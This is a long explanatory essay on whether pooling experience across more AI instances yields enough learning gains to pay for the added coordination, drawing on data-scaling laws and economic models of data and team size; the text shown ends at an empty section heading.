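# Diminishing returns to pooled experience: does doubling the number of learning AI instances pay for the added coordination?

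## How error falls with data, and what doubling the learners changes

Many copies of an AI system can run at once and learn from each other's work. A carmaker can install the same driving software in every car it sells, gather recordings from the cars, train a better version on them and send it to the whole fleet. Warehouse robots can share records of failed grasps, and software agents can share records of the jobs they completed or failed.

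An *instance* is one running copy of such a system, for example one robot, car, or software agent. A *collective* is a group of instances that share what they learn. Its *pooled experience* is the combined record of what all its instances did, which the developer uses to improve the system they all run.

Adding instances increases the pooled experience, which reduces mistakes. But doubling the experience usually cuts mistakes by far less than half, while somebody still has to move, check and merge twice as many records. At some size, the extra learning may stop being worth the extra coordination. Whether that happens depends heavily on how error falls as data grows, which researchers have measured in some detail.

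### Loss and the power law

The best-studied measure of error is the loss of a language model. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at one in ten, the loss is 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common measure for comparing AI developers. The arithmetic below also works for error measures in other fields, such as the share of images a system mislabels or the number of wrong characters in a transcript.

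Across a wide range of tasks, loss falls with the amount of training data D roughly as

L(D) = E + B·D^(−β)

This is the data scaling law. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Text has a floor because nobody can predict it fully. For example, two people given the same half-finished sentence will often finish it differently. The rest, B·D^(−β), is the reducible loss, R, which more data can remove. B sets the size of R and depends on the units of D and on how good the training method is. The smaller the scaling exponent β, the more slowly R shrinks as data is added.

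*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimates E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, with D in tokens, from more than 400 language models trained at DeepMind. Its formula also includes a term for the loss caused by limited model size. For Chinchilla, the paper's model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, which is the floor of 1.69 plus 0.084 for limited size and 0.163 for limited data.

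Doubling the data lowers the reducible loss from 0.163 to 0.134, a cut of 17.6%, and lowers the total loss by 1.5%. A percentage reduction therefore means little unless the reader knows which loss it refers to.

### What another instance adds

Suppose that N instances each contribute the same amount of fresh experience, d, and that the system learns from nothing else. (In the scaling literature N usually means the size of the model; here it counts instances.) Then D = dN, the reducible loss is R = B·(dN)^(−β), and doubling the collective gives

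R(2N) / R(N) = 2^(−β)

Everything else cancels, so the gain per doubling, meaning the fraction of reducible loss that a doubling removes, is 1 − 2^(−β). This fraction is the same for a collective going from ten robots to twenty as for one going from ten million to twenty million, but the larger collective has to add ten million robots to get it, rather than ten.

For a single newcomer, differentiate R with respect to N:

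dR/dN = −β·R/N

One more instance therefore cuts the reducible loss R by about βR/N. This reduction shrinks as N grows, mainly because of the division by N. With β = 0.28 and 1,000 instances, adding one removes 0.028% of the reducible loss. With a million instances, adding one removes 0.000028% of a reducible loss that is already only a seventh as large.

| Scaling exponent β | Cut in R per doubling | Doublings needed to halve R | Growth in instances needed to halve R | Cut in R from one more instance, at N = 1,000 |
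|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 20 | about 1,050,000-fold | 0.005% |
| 0.095 | 6.4% | 10.5 | about 1,475-fold | 0.0095% |
| 0.28 | 17.6% | 3.6 | about 12-fold | 0.028% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 2 | 4-fold | 0.05% |

Halving R takes 1/β doublings, so small differences between small exponents matter a lot. A collective of 100 robots would have to grow to about 1,200 to halve its reducible loss if β = 0.28, and to about 105 million if β = 0.05.

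The bottom row is the rate from elementary statistics. Suppose n robots each make one independent, noisy measurement of the same thing, such as the weight of a crate, with a typical error of σ. Some readings are high and some are low, so the errors partly cancel in the average. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the readings has variance nσ² and the average has variance σ²/n. The average's typical error is the square root of that, σ/√n. Quadrupling the number of robots therefore halves the error, so the exponent is 0.5.

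Even this benchmark depends on how the error is measured. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) analyses a learner that only counts which word follows which and turns the counts into probabilities. The learner's excess loss falls as 1/D, an exponent of 1. This is consistent with the benchmark of 0.5 because, near the optimum, excess loss grows with the square of the error in the probabilities, so halving that error quarters the excess loss. An exponent of 0.5 is still the more useful reference for training large language models. Hoffmann and colleagues took it from the theory of step-by-step training methods that see each example once, and they expected the data term to fall no faster than this.

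Much depends on the data being fresh. Two cars that drive the same road on the same morning record nearly the same data, so D grows more slowly than N. Training again on old records helps much less than training on new ones. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. The loss fell for a while, then started to rise as the model overfit its training text.

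An existing stock of data also weakens the effect of adding instances. If the system already has D₀ from elsewhere, total data is D₀ + dN, so doubling the number of instances adds much less than a doubling of data until their own contribution is much larger than D₀. The table therefore shows a favorable case for growth, at least in terms of the amount of data.

### Where the law came from

Theorists had long predicted that error should fall as a power of the amount of data, typically with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested this at the Chinese company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, using roughly fifty years of processor time. They took leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, cut each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best model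 at each size. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents were smaller than predicted: about 0.07 for models that predict words, 0.09 for models that predict characters, 0.13 for translation, and 0.3 for speech and images.

They also sketched what lies on either side of the power law. With too little data a system can only guess, and their image classifiers did about as well as chance until they had some 25 pictures of each kind of object. With enough data the curve should flatten out at the floor, though none of their real applications got that far. A very young collective's total error might therefore fall little with the first doublings, then by a steady fraction with each doubling, and eventually hardly at all.

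Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, applied the method to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They trained on subsets of a web-text collection, stopped each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling, and fitted L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training set and D_c is about 54 trillion. A second fit, to model size and data together, gave an exponent of 0.103 for data. Neither formula has a floor, although they noted that the loss must eventually level off above zero.

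Hoffmann and colleagues added the floor to the formula two years later. They mainly wanted to know how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. They found that both should grow at about the same rate, and they estimated the exponent of 0.28 in the same work.

Recent estimates are similar. Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss can go when data is scarce and computing power is unlimited, so their results best match a question about data alone. Their three training recipes gave exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96, so doubling the data removes about 15% of the reducible loss. These numbers are uncertain because each curve has three free parameters fitted to only four dataset sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the team itself expected noise.

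Barkeshli and colleagues reanalyzed the DeepMind results and got an exponent of 0.37, compared with 0.28 in the original analysis. When they fitted each model size separately, most of the exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6. The choice of fitting method alone can therefore move the gain per doubling from under 18% to over 22%. The exponent also differs between tasks; *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), for instance, computes it from statistical patterns in the text.

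All these fits vary the data and hold the training recipe roughly constant. Year-to-year progress also reflects bigger computers and better methods, and it can be much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 OpenAI models scored on the same sample of the company's own code. The models' loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This sevenfold acceleration is compatible with a small β, but it means that a curve fitted in 2022 may be a poor guide to what a 2026 system gets out of the same data.

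### Fits with a floor and fits without one

The table's exponents, 0.095 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for DeepMind's, measure the decline of different quantities, so the gap between them does not mean that DeepMind's models learned from data three times as fast.

If the true law has a floor, a 1% increase in data lowers the reducible loss R by about β percent, but it lowers the total loss L by only about β·R/L percent, because the floor doesn't change. A fit without a floor treats all of L as reducible, so its exponent is roughly β·R/L instead of β. R/L falls as data grows, so the true curve flattens on logarithmic axes, while the fitted curve is a straight line.

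Ignoring the loss floor can make a β of 0.28 look like one of about 0.1. For a model so large that its size no longer limits it, the DeepMind law gives a loss of 2.93 at 1 billion tokens and 2.34 at 10 billion. Fitting a power law with no floor to those two points gives an exponent of about 0.098, almost exactly the OpenAI figure. The same calculation over the full range of OpenAI's dataset sizes, 22 million to 23 billion tokens, gives about 0.13. The near-match is partly luck, because the two teams used different text and cut it into tokens differently.

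The predicted gains are also similar when both are measured as a share of total loss. Under the OpenAI law, doubling the data lowers the loss by 6.4%. Under the DeepMind law, it lowers the loss by 7.5% when starting from 1 billion tokens and by 4.9% when starting from 10 billion.

The two formulas diverge at larger amounts of data. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the OpenAI formula still predicts that the next doubling will cut the loss by 6.4%, and it gives a loss of about 1.41, which is below the floor that the DeepMind team estimated. For a large collective, a formula without a floor therefore understates how fast the reducible part of the loss shrinks and overstates how long the total loss will keep falling.

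Barkeshli and colleagues warned that fitting a curve without a constant for the error floor can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Their worked example is about model size rather than the amount of data, but the algebra is the same. Hestness and colleagues' translation results show a similar difference. The exponents were 0.30 and 0.36 for two models of fixed size, where the fit included a constant, and 0.128 for the best model at each data size, where it did not. Part of that gap has another cause, because the constant in the fixed-size fits also absorbs error from the models' limited size.

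### What a doubling has to pay for

A flat curve also makes it hard to estimate how much data a target requires. Rearranging the law shows that a small relative error in R causes a relative error about 1/β times as large in that estimate. A 5% error in R puts the estimate off by roughly 18% when β is 0.28 and by more than half when β is 0.095.

*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2022) shows that small errors in predicted accuracy can accompany large errors in the predicted amount of data needed. The researchers fitted several curves, including a power law with an added constant, to the accuracy of an image classifier trained on up to 600,000 pictures, then extrapolated to 900,000. The predicted accuracies were off by 1% to 6%, while the predicted number of pictures needed to reach the target accuracy was off by 120,000 to 310,000. An operator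 estimating how many more cars to put on the road faces the same kind of error as the estimate of pictures needed.

The extra records also need preparation before use. The same team estimates that outlining the cars in 100,000 driving images, at ten cars per image, takes between 170 and 460 days of round-the-clock work. Besides labelling, the overhead of a larger collective can include communication, waiting and merging what different instances learned.

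Suppose that doubling a collective raises the share of each instance's working time spent on coordination from 10% to 15%. Productive time drops from 90% to 85%, so each instance gets 5.6% less done before any improvement in skill. The doubling also lowers reducible loss by 3.4%, 6.4% or 17.6%, depending on β. Whether that makes up for the added overhead depends on how much useful work the lower loss produces. A system with 6% less reducible error may do 6% more useful work, hardly any more, or much more. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the return look very poor, because if accuracy means one divided by loss, the 2020 fit implies that data must grow as roughly the eleventh power of accuracy. However, the essay also acknowledges that the financial returns could grow much faster than accuracy does.

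## The case that growth stops paying

### The eleventh power

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads the scaling laws as bad news. Under OpenAI's 2020 fit, data has to grow as about the 11th power of accuracy, so raising accuracy by 10% takes about 2.7 times as much data, and doubling it takes about 1,475 times as much. Model size and computing have to grow even faster, as the 13th and 20th powers of accuracy. In one of OpenAI's graphs, the loss halves from 6 to 3 while computing rises a millionfold.

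Ord takes his standard from computer science, where people roughly call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of what they ask for. That power is rarely above 3. He also thinks the usual charts make the results look better than they are. Both axes are logarithmic, and the plotting software crops them so that the line runs from corner to corner, which makes a steep power law and a weak one look the same.

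Better training methods don't change Ord's conclusion. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. In his view, this reduces the computing needed by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. By the same logic, a robot operator who adopts a better method gets more out of its existing robots, but doubling their accuracy from there still requires multiplying their number by the same factor as before.

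Ord adds that DeepMind's 2022 results look even worse, because their loss curve flattens on logarithmic axes. That point is weaker, because the curve flattens as it nears a floor that the loss cannot go below. If the operator cares only about removable errors, DeepMind's exponent of 0.28 implies roughly a 3.6th power instead of Ord's 11th.

Ord was writing about single models trained with more and more resources, but the same arithmetic applies to a collective in which each instance adds the same amount of new data.

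### A ceiling on what data can do

Even with a relationship as steep as an 11th power, an operator with enough robots could always double their accuracy again. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) gives a reason why the gains should eventually stop altogether.

Each firm in their model has to choose a production technique without knowing which one is currently best. The best technique is the sum of a slowly drifting part, θ, and a fresh random shock each period that no data can predict. The further the firm's choice lies from the best technique, the worse its product. Every sale generates data, and each data point is a noisy reading of θ. In the simplest version of the model,

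expected quality = Ā − 1/Ω − σ²

Here Ā is the quality that a perfect choice would give, σ² is the variance of the unpredictable shock, and Ω is the firm's "stock of knowledge", defined as one divided by the expected squared error of its forecast of θ. Each independent reading adds the same amount to Ω, so with many readings 1/Ω falls roughly in inverse proportion to their number. That is a scaling exponent of 1, much better than any of the language-model estimates. Quality still can't rise above Ā − σ², so a collective can learn very efficiently and still run out of possible gains.

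Knowledge also goes stale because θ keeps drifting. If a firm gets no new data for one period, its stock of knowledge shrinks from Ω to Ω/(ρ² + vΩ), where ρ measures how persistent θ is and v is the variance of its drift. A larger stock loses a larger share of its value, and what remains is always less than 1/v. A carmaker with an enormous archive of last year's street recordings faces this problem when it needs to know which lanes are closed this week.

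Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that data alone can sustain growth only if two unlikely conditions both hold. Perfect forecasts would have to make output infinite, and nothing that affects tomorrow's production could be truly random. They find the first condition hard to believe, because an economy that knew tomorrow's state could at best produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is finite.

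Data is non-rival, meaning that any number of firms or AI copies can use it at once without using it up. Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that this makes data abundant, but that abundance does little for growth once there is hardly anything left to learn from more data. Fitting the model to the US economy, they estimated that unlimited data would have raised output by almost 30% in 2003 but by only 12% in 2018, because firms had already gained much of the benefit by then.

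The long-run result follows closely from the assumption that quality has a maximum, and the two economists acknowledge that some of their predictions are unsurprising given their assumptions. The model also allows increasing returns early on, because a firm with more data makes better products, sells more of them and so collects still more data. A small collective could be in that phase, in which case the next doubling may add more than the last. Quality also has no maximum if firms use data for research that permanently improves the technology. Software agents that do research might improve it in this way, but warehouse robots that learn to drop fewer boxes probably don't.

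### When one more member costs more than it brings

A ceiling makes further growth pointless, but growth does harm only if something gets worse as the group gets bigger. Economists have long suggested coordination costs. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a reprint of their 1992 article, asked why workers don't specialize without limit. In their model, a team of n identical workers divides a job into n equal parts. Workers get better at their parts as the parts get narrower, so output per member rises with n, but so does the cost per member of coordinating them.

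With a power law on each side, net output per member is

y = G·n^g − K·n^k

where G and g set the size and growth of the gain, and K and k those of the cost. Output per member peaks where one more member adds as much cost as benefit, that is, where g·G·n^(g−1) = k·K·n^(k−1). Solving for n gives the best team size:

n* = (gG / kK)^(1/(k − g))

This is a peak only if coordination overhead grows faster than the gain, meaning k exceeds g. For collectives that learn from pooled experience, g is probably small, so overhead that grows even moderately with size will eventually overtake the gain.

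Becker and Murphy point out that most pediatricians don't specialize in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. They also ask why the pin factories of Adam Smith's England didn't merge and divide the work further. They suspect that combining the factories would have cost more than it gained, though they admit that the factories may have served different local markets.

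Becker and Murphy's model carries over to AI more easily for the gains than for the coordination costs. The gain in their model comes from specialization, whereas copies gain by learning from each other's records, but the algebra only needs a gain that rises with n. The costs they list are shirking, which gets more tempting as each member's share of the output shrinks; hold-ups, in which a member whose part is indispensable demands a larger share; and breakdowns in communication. Copies of one system that work for one owner don't divide a wage, so shirking and hold-ups may matter much less among them.

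The remaining overhead is communication, and some people expect even this to disappear. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a future AI that sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. The copies exchange their internal numerical states instead of words, with almost no miscommunication. This is a forecast, and today's instances still spend time on messages, checks and merging. But it is a fair reason not to assume that coordination overhead grows in AI organizations as it does in human ones.

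The best team size can also change. In Becker and Murphy's model, specialization becomes more rewarding as general knowledge grows, so teams get larger. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the opposite result for people who work with AI agents. Better agents make each person produce more output for colleagues to integrate, so each extra person adds more coordination work. In its worked example, the best team shrinks from 100 people without AI to about 18 with agents that make the work ten times faster. Whether more capable robots should work in larger or smaller collectives depends on whether the coordination burden grows with the number of members or with the amount they produce.

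### An argument in pieces

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument that as an AI collective grows, each copy benefits less from pooling more experience and spends a larger share of its time on coordination, until further growth isn't worthwhile. The parts of the argument come from Ord's exponents, Farboodi and Veldkamp's ceiling, and Becker and Murphy's team.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of agents that multiplies or dies out depending on how much work its members do together. In the main version, their combined work is proportional to their number, N. An appendix lets it grow more slowly than N, to allow for coordination overhead and duplicated searches, or faster, to allow for pooled discoveries. As long as combined work is a power of N, these changes only move the threshold above which the population grows. They don't create a size beyond which adding agents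 stops being worthwhile, because each added agent still increases total work.

Other recent work finds diminishing returns and harder coordination in larger groups of agents, but without pooled training. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, reports that larger communities of language-model agents perform better, with clearly diminishing returns, and get harder to coordinate. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites tests in which Anthropic ran teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores kept rising with team size, but by less and less. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Ord estimated from OpenAI's published curves for one security benchmark that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen agents about twice as many again. In these cases the agents cooperate on a task, but nobody retrains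 the underlying model on what they did, so the results are more about coordination than learning.

### When a doubling pays

Putting the pieces together takes one formula. Let q(N) be the useful output of one copy in a collective of N, relative to a copy that works and learns alone. Pooling experience cuts errors in proportion to N^(−β). If useful output rises in inverse proportion to errors, it grows as N^β. To allow for other links between errors and output, call the power γ, with γ = β in this simple case. Coordination takes up a share u(N) of each copy's working time, so

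q(N) = N^γ·(1 − u(N))

Doubling the collective multiplies the learning term by 2^γ and changes productive time from 1 − u(N) to 1 − u(2N). Output per copy therefore holds up or improves when

2^γ·(1 − u(2N)) ≥ 1 − u(N)

With γ = 0.095, the exponent from the 2020 fit, 2^γ is 1.068, so a doubling raises output per copy as long as each copy loses less than 6.4% of its productive time. In the earlier example, where overhead rises from 10% to 15% of working time, output per copy goes up by only 0.9%. With γ = 0.05, it would go down by 2.2%.

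The test measures output per copy. Total output peaks later, because each doubling also doubles the number of workers. The formula leaves out the central computing bill for retraining, which would count against growth, and assumes the collective started with no data from elsewhere.

Setting γ = β also overstates the gain for a system that is already good at its job. A robot that picks 90% of items correctly can't improve its output by more than 11%, however much it learns, which is a small-scale example of Farboodi and Veldkamp's ceiling. Cutting its errors by 6.4% raises its correct picks by only 0.7%, so losing more than about 0.7% of its productive time would cancel the gain.

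Whether a collective passes the test depends on how u grows, and three simple patterns give very different answers.

**Everyone talks to everyone.** Suppose that each copy spends 1% of its time on each of the others. Then u = 0.01(N − 1), and a collective of 101 would do nothing but talk. Output per copy is N^0.095·(1.01 − 0.01N). Setting its derivative to zero gives

N = 101·γ/(1 + γ) = 8.8

so the best size is about 9 copies, at which each produces 13% more than it would alone. Going from 8 copies to 16 already lowers output per copy. A much steeper learning curve helps surprisingly little. With γ = 0.28 the peak moves to 22 copies, and no exponent, however large, can move it past 101.

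**Each doubling adds five percentage points of overhead.** Suppose overhead is zero for a lone copy, 5% for two, 10% for four, and so on. This is much gentler on large groups but harsher on small ones. Productive time falls from 80% to 75% when the collective grows from 16 to 32 copies, a loss of 6.25%, which is just inside the limit. Going from 32 to 64 loses 6.7%, which exceeds it. Output per copy therefore rises with each doubling up to 32 copies, but the total gain over those five doublings is only 4%.

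In this pattern, whether doubling the number of copies is worth the added coordination depends heavily on the exponent γ. Doubling yields a net gain up to 32,768 copies when γ = 0.28, but even the first doubling is a net loss when γ = 0.05.

**Copies report up a tree.** In a reporting tree each copy except the one at the top has a single supervisor, so N copies have N − 1 links between them. If a link takes a share c of the working time of the copy at each end, the average overhead is

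u = 2c(N − 1)/N

which levels off just below 2c. Doubling the collective adds only c/N to u. The extra overhead halves with every doubling, while the learning gain stays at 6.8%. As long as c is below about 6.4%, every doubling pays, starting with the first. (These are averages; a copy with many subordinates would spend far more of its time on coordination than one with none.)

| Copies | Everyone talks to everyone, 1% per partner | Five points per doubling | Reporting tree, c = 1% |
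|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +5.7% | +1.5% | +5.7% |
| 8 | +13.3% | +3.6% | +19.7% |
| 16 | +10.6% | +4.1% | +27.7% |
| 32 | −4.1% | +4.2% | +36.3% |
| 64 | −45.1% | +3.9% | +45.5% |
| 1,024 | no time left for work | −3.4% | +89.3% |

The percentages compare output per copy with that of a lone copy, all at γ = 0.095. With the same weak learning curve, the best group size can be 9, 32 or unlimited, depending on which copies have to communicate. The shape of the overhead can therefore matter more than the exponent. Tripling the exponent in a group where every copy communicates with every other raises the best size from 9 to 22, while switching the same group to a low-overhead tree removes the limit. The five-point pattern is the exception, because its learning gain and added overhead are so close that a small change in either determines whether adding copies helps.

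Judging growth one doubling at a time can mislead when a coordination tree has high overhead. With c = 20%, the first doubling cuts output per copy by 15%, and at 8 copies each produces 21% less than it would alone. After that, overhead barely rises and the gains from learning make up for it, so that by 256 copies each produces slightly more than a lone copy. An operator who stopped at the first doubling that lowered output per copy would never reach that size.

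How large a real group can usefully grow also seems to depend on how its members communicate. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), the efficient number of agents is one when agents debate in free text, and five to ten under the best of the communication schemes compared. Part of the reason is that extra agents help little if they all make the same mistakes. This is a problem for collectives of identical copies, which are more likely than most groups to share errors.

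*Avalon-M1* describes a much larger group, which had on the order of ten thousand agents running at once when it proved the Navier-Stokes result at OpenAI. Agents could message others within their group, while researchers moved agents between problems and carried insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the number of agents helped.

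### Returns that shrink at a known rate

People who work on scaling tend to find talk of diminishing returns uninformative. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued, in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then read a hundred more would probably not know even twice as much. He expected the same of language models. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that this was true and everyone in the field already knew it. Returns to data had diminished from the start, at a rate that researchers had measured and used to plan their models. The important questions were how fast they diminished and why. A one-line note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean results worse than the known power laws predict.

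Gwern's reply is right about the learning half of the argument. Diminishing returns alone can't make q(N) peak, because every doubling brings the same percentage gain. For a peak, either overhead has to cancel that gain or output has to approach a ceiling. Gwern also pointed out that "more data" in this field tends to mean ten times more, and that developers could find that much. This may also be true of software agents, since an operator can run ten times as many by renting more computers, whereas a carmaker has to sell more cars to enlarge its fleet.

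But a known rate of return is reassuring only if we also know how much coordination it requires, which the reply doesn't address. The rate is also less settled than it looked in 2024. Cotra and Denain date the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining progress to February 2026. That same month, Ord was predicting a slowdown. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that adding more chips was becoming less effective at producing useful gains from pretraining, and that the boost AI progress gets from scaling would roughly halve. He allowed that new methods might keep arriving, each adding its own S-shaped curve on top of the last.

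The acceleration counts against that forecast, at least for pretraining. It is weaker evidence against Ord's arithmetic, because the figures don't isolate the effect of more data. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

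A stronger challenge to the pessimistic case is Ord's concession that financial returns could grow faster than the resources spent, not just faster than accuracy. In the break-even rule, this means that γ could be well above β. With γ = 1, a doubling would pay unless it took away more than half of each copy's productive time. But Ord is skeptical of the evidence offered so far. When a reader pointed to OpenAI's figures, in which computing and revenue both roughly triple each year, he replied that the revenue was probably paying for the computers.

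OpenAI's loss figures also give the concession some support. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and credits nearly all of the progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If models can become that much more useful while their loss barely changes, a loss curve is a poor guide to γ.

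## The case that small gains pay because every copy receives them

### One lesson, many users

When one robot learns how to grip a shrink-wrapped tray, its operator can install the improvement in every other robot at almost no extra cost. Like data, the lesson is non-rival. The value of an extra instance's experience is therefore the improvement in one copy multiplied by the number of copies that receive it.

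One more instance cuts each copy's reducible loss by about βR/N. If N copies receive the improvement, the total reduction is

N × βR/N = βR

The N cancels. The gain to the whole collective still shrinks as the collective grows, but only as slowly as R itself.

Suppose that each of 1,000 warehouse robots drops ten boxes a day that it could have learned to hold, and that β is 0.28.

| Robots | Avoidable drops per robot per day | Daily drops one more robot's experience saves each robot | Daily drops it saves the whole fleet |
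|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0028 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.00015 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 0.000008 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 0.0000004 | 0.4 |

As the fleet grows a thousandfold, the benefit per robot becomes about 7,000 times smaller, but the total benefit falls only to a seventh. With β = 0.095, the total falls by about half, from 0.95 boxes a day to 0.49. So in the largest fleet, the newcomer contributes slightly more under the flatter learning curve, because the other robots have more mistakes left to avoid.

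The newcomer adds R drops of its own and saves the others βR, so the fleet's total number of drops goes up. Growth is still worthwhile because the newcomer also moves boxes. If output per copy grows as N^γ and there is no overhead, total output grows as N^(1+γ). One more copy then adds its own output plus a further γ times that amount, spread over all the others. With γ = 0.095, a newcomer adds 1.095 times one copy's output, whether it joins a collective of a thousand or ten million. Doubling the collective multiplies total output by 2.14, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

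Ord's exponents are compatible with this argument. Errors are as hard to remove as he says, but each small reduction applies to more copies as the collective grows.

### Train once, deploy many

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, derive increasing returns from computing power instead of experience. Training a leading model often takes tens of thousands of processors, while running one copy takes a few dozen, so developers can spread the cost of one training run over many copies. In the argument, which Epoch AI published, output is f(T, I), where T is the computing that goes into training the model and I is the computing that goes into running it. There are two assumptions:

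1. For a given model, output is proportional to I, so twice as many copies do twice as much work: f(T, I) = g(T)·I.
2. Developers can trade training against running at a steady rate. Dividing T by any number x and multiplying I by x^c leaves output unchanged: f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c).

For example, a developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which takes more computing at first but less on every later run. Or the developer can train the model less, then have it attempt each problem many times and keep the best attempt. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that a model with ten times the training needs about a tenth of the computing to run when doing the same work.

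Setting x = T in the second assumption gives f(T, I) = f(1, I·T^c). By the first assumption, this equals

g(1)·I·T^c

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I·T^c. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or by four if c = 1.

In practice, the trade works only over a limited range, typically a few factors of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu show that returns still increase if T and I grow together, because their ratio then stays within that range. They expect this to break down eventually, because every product takes some minimum amount of computing. Producing an original token, for instance, can't take much less than one arithmetic operation. They don't estimate how many doublings the increasing returns would last. They also hold prices fixed, although a large increase in AI output could lower the price of that output.

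The first assumption leaves out coordination overhead. The paper applies the formula to an imaginary economy in which AIs make the chips that run more AIs, and growth keeps accelerating. But it lists the model's unrealistic features, including the assumption that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers.

T also measures computing, not experience. A developer can double T without deploying more robots, and new robots raise it only if someone trains on their records. The argument carries over with pooled experience D in place of T only if D grows in proportion to the number of copies, the operator has enough computing to train on it, and each doubling of D raises output per copy by the same factor, 2^γ. Total output then again grows as N^(1+γ), with γ in place of c.

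Epoch AI's estimate that c is around 1 is little reason to expect γ to be around 1, because extra training compute can be used for a bigger model or for practice on generated problems, as well as for more data.

The estimate does help explain how a flat loss curve can go with large savings. Ord calculates that accuracy rises only as about the 20th root of computing. But c measures how much computing at run time the extra training replaces, and reaching the same quality by making a model try thousands of times also takes a great deal of computing. Experience could save effort in the same way. An agent that has learned to use a company's software may need far fewer attempts at each job, even if its error rate on any single step barely changes.

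### Data as a by-product of sales

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, get increasing returns from experience itself. In their model, each unit that a firm sells creates one unit of data, much as each trip in a self-driving car produces recordings that improve later trips. A firm with L workers and D units of data produces

Y = D^η·L

where η measures how much data matters. The data that the firm can use is

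D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]·Y

Here N is the number of firms, x is the share of a firm's own data that it uses, x̃ is the share of every other firm's data that it gets, and α is the weight on its own data.

Here, as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, more data leads to more sales, and more sales generate more data. The successive rounds add up to 1 + η + η² + …, which is 1/(1 − η). As a result, when firms share data, output per person grows with population raised to the power η/(1 − η). Having more kinds of goods to choose from adds a separate effect.

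With η = 0.06, the value that the two economists prefer, the power is 0.064, so doubling the population raises output per person by only 4.5% through data. But if a firm's own data and other firms' data have equal weight, 1,000 firms that share all their data produce 55% more per worker than 1,000 firms of the same size that learn only from their own customers.

The same feedback could help a collective of AI copies. The analysis so far assumes that each copy contributes a fixed amount of experience, but a more productive copy finishes more jobs and so produces more records. If records grow in proportion to output, γ/(1 − γ) replaces γ. This raises a γ of 0.095 only to 0.105, but it raises a γ of 0.28 to 0.39.

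The 0.06 is a rough guess. In the 2019 working paper, Jones and Tonetti suppose that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP, which in their model implies an η of 0.0625. They treat 10% of GDP, which gives about 0.12, as an upper bound. They also estimate how errors in image recognition fall with the number of training pictures, and get five exponents between 0.033 and 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. These exponents would equal η if productivity were one divided by the error rate, but Jones and Tonetti see no particular reason to assume that. They take the image results only as support for the power-law form.

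Jones and Tonetti's power law puts no ceiling on the gains from data, unlike Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. They chose it partly to keep the algebra manageable, and they suspect that sharing would still raise productivity if the returns to data were bounded. Their 2020 slides list two other simplifications. They assume that all data is equally useful to every firm, which overstates the benefit of pooling. They also assume that all data becomes worthless after one period, which understates the benefit by leaving out the value of a growing archive.

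The benefit of a larger economy also depends on how widely firms share data. If each firm sells its data to ten others, a larger economy brings no extra data benefit, because the same number of firms learn from each record. If each firm sells to a quarter of the others, the full effect remains. A robot that learns the quirks of one building's shelves is in the first situation, however many robots its maker sells, while one that learns to grip a common type of box is closer to the second.

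### Copies that learn on the job

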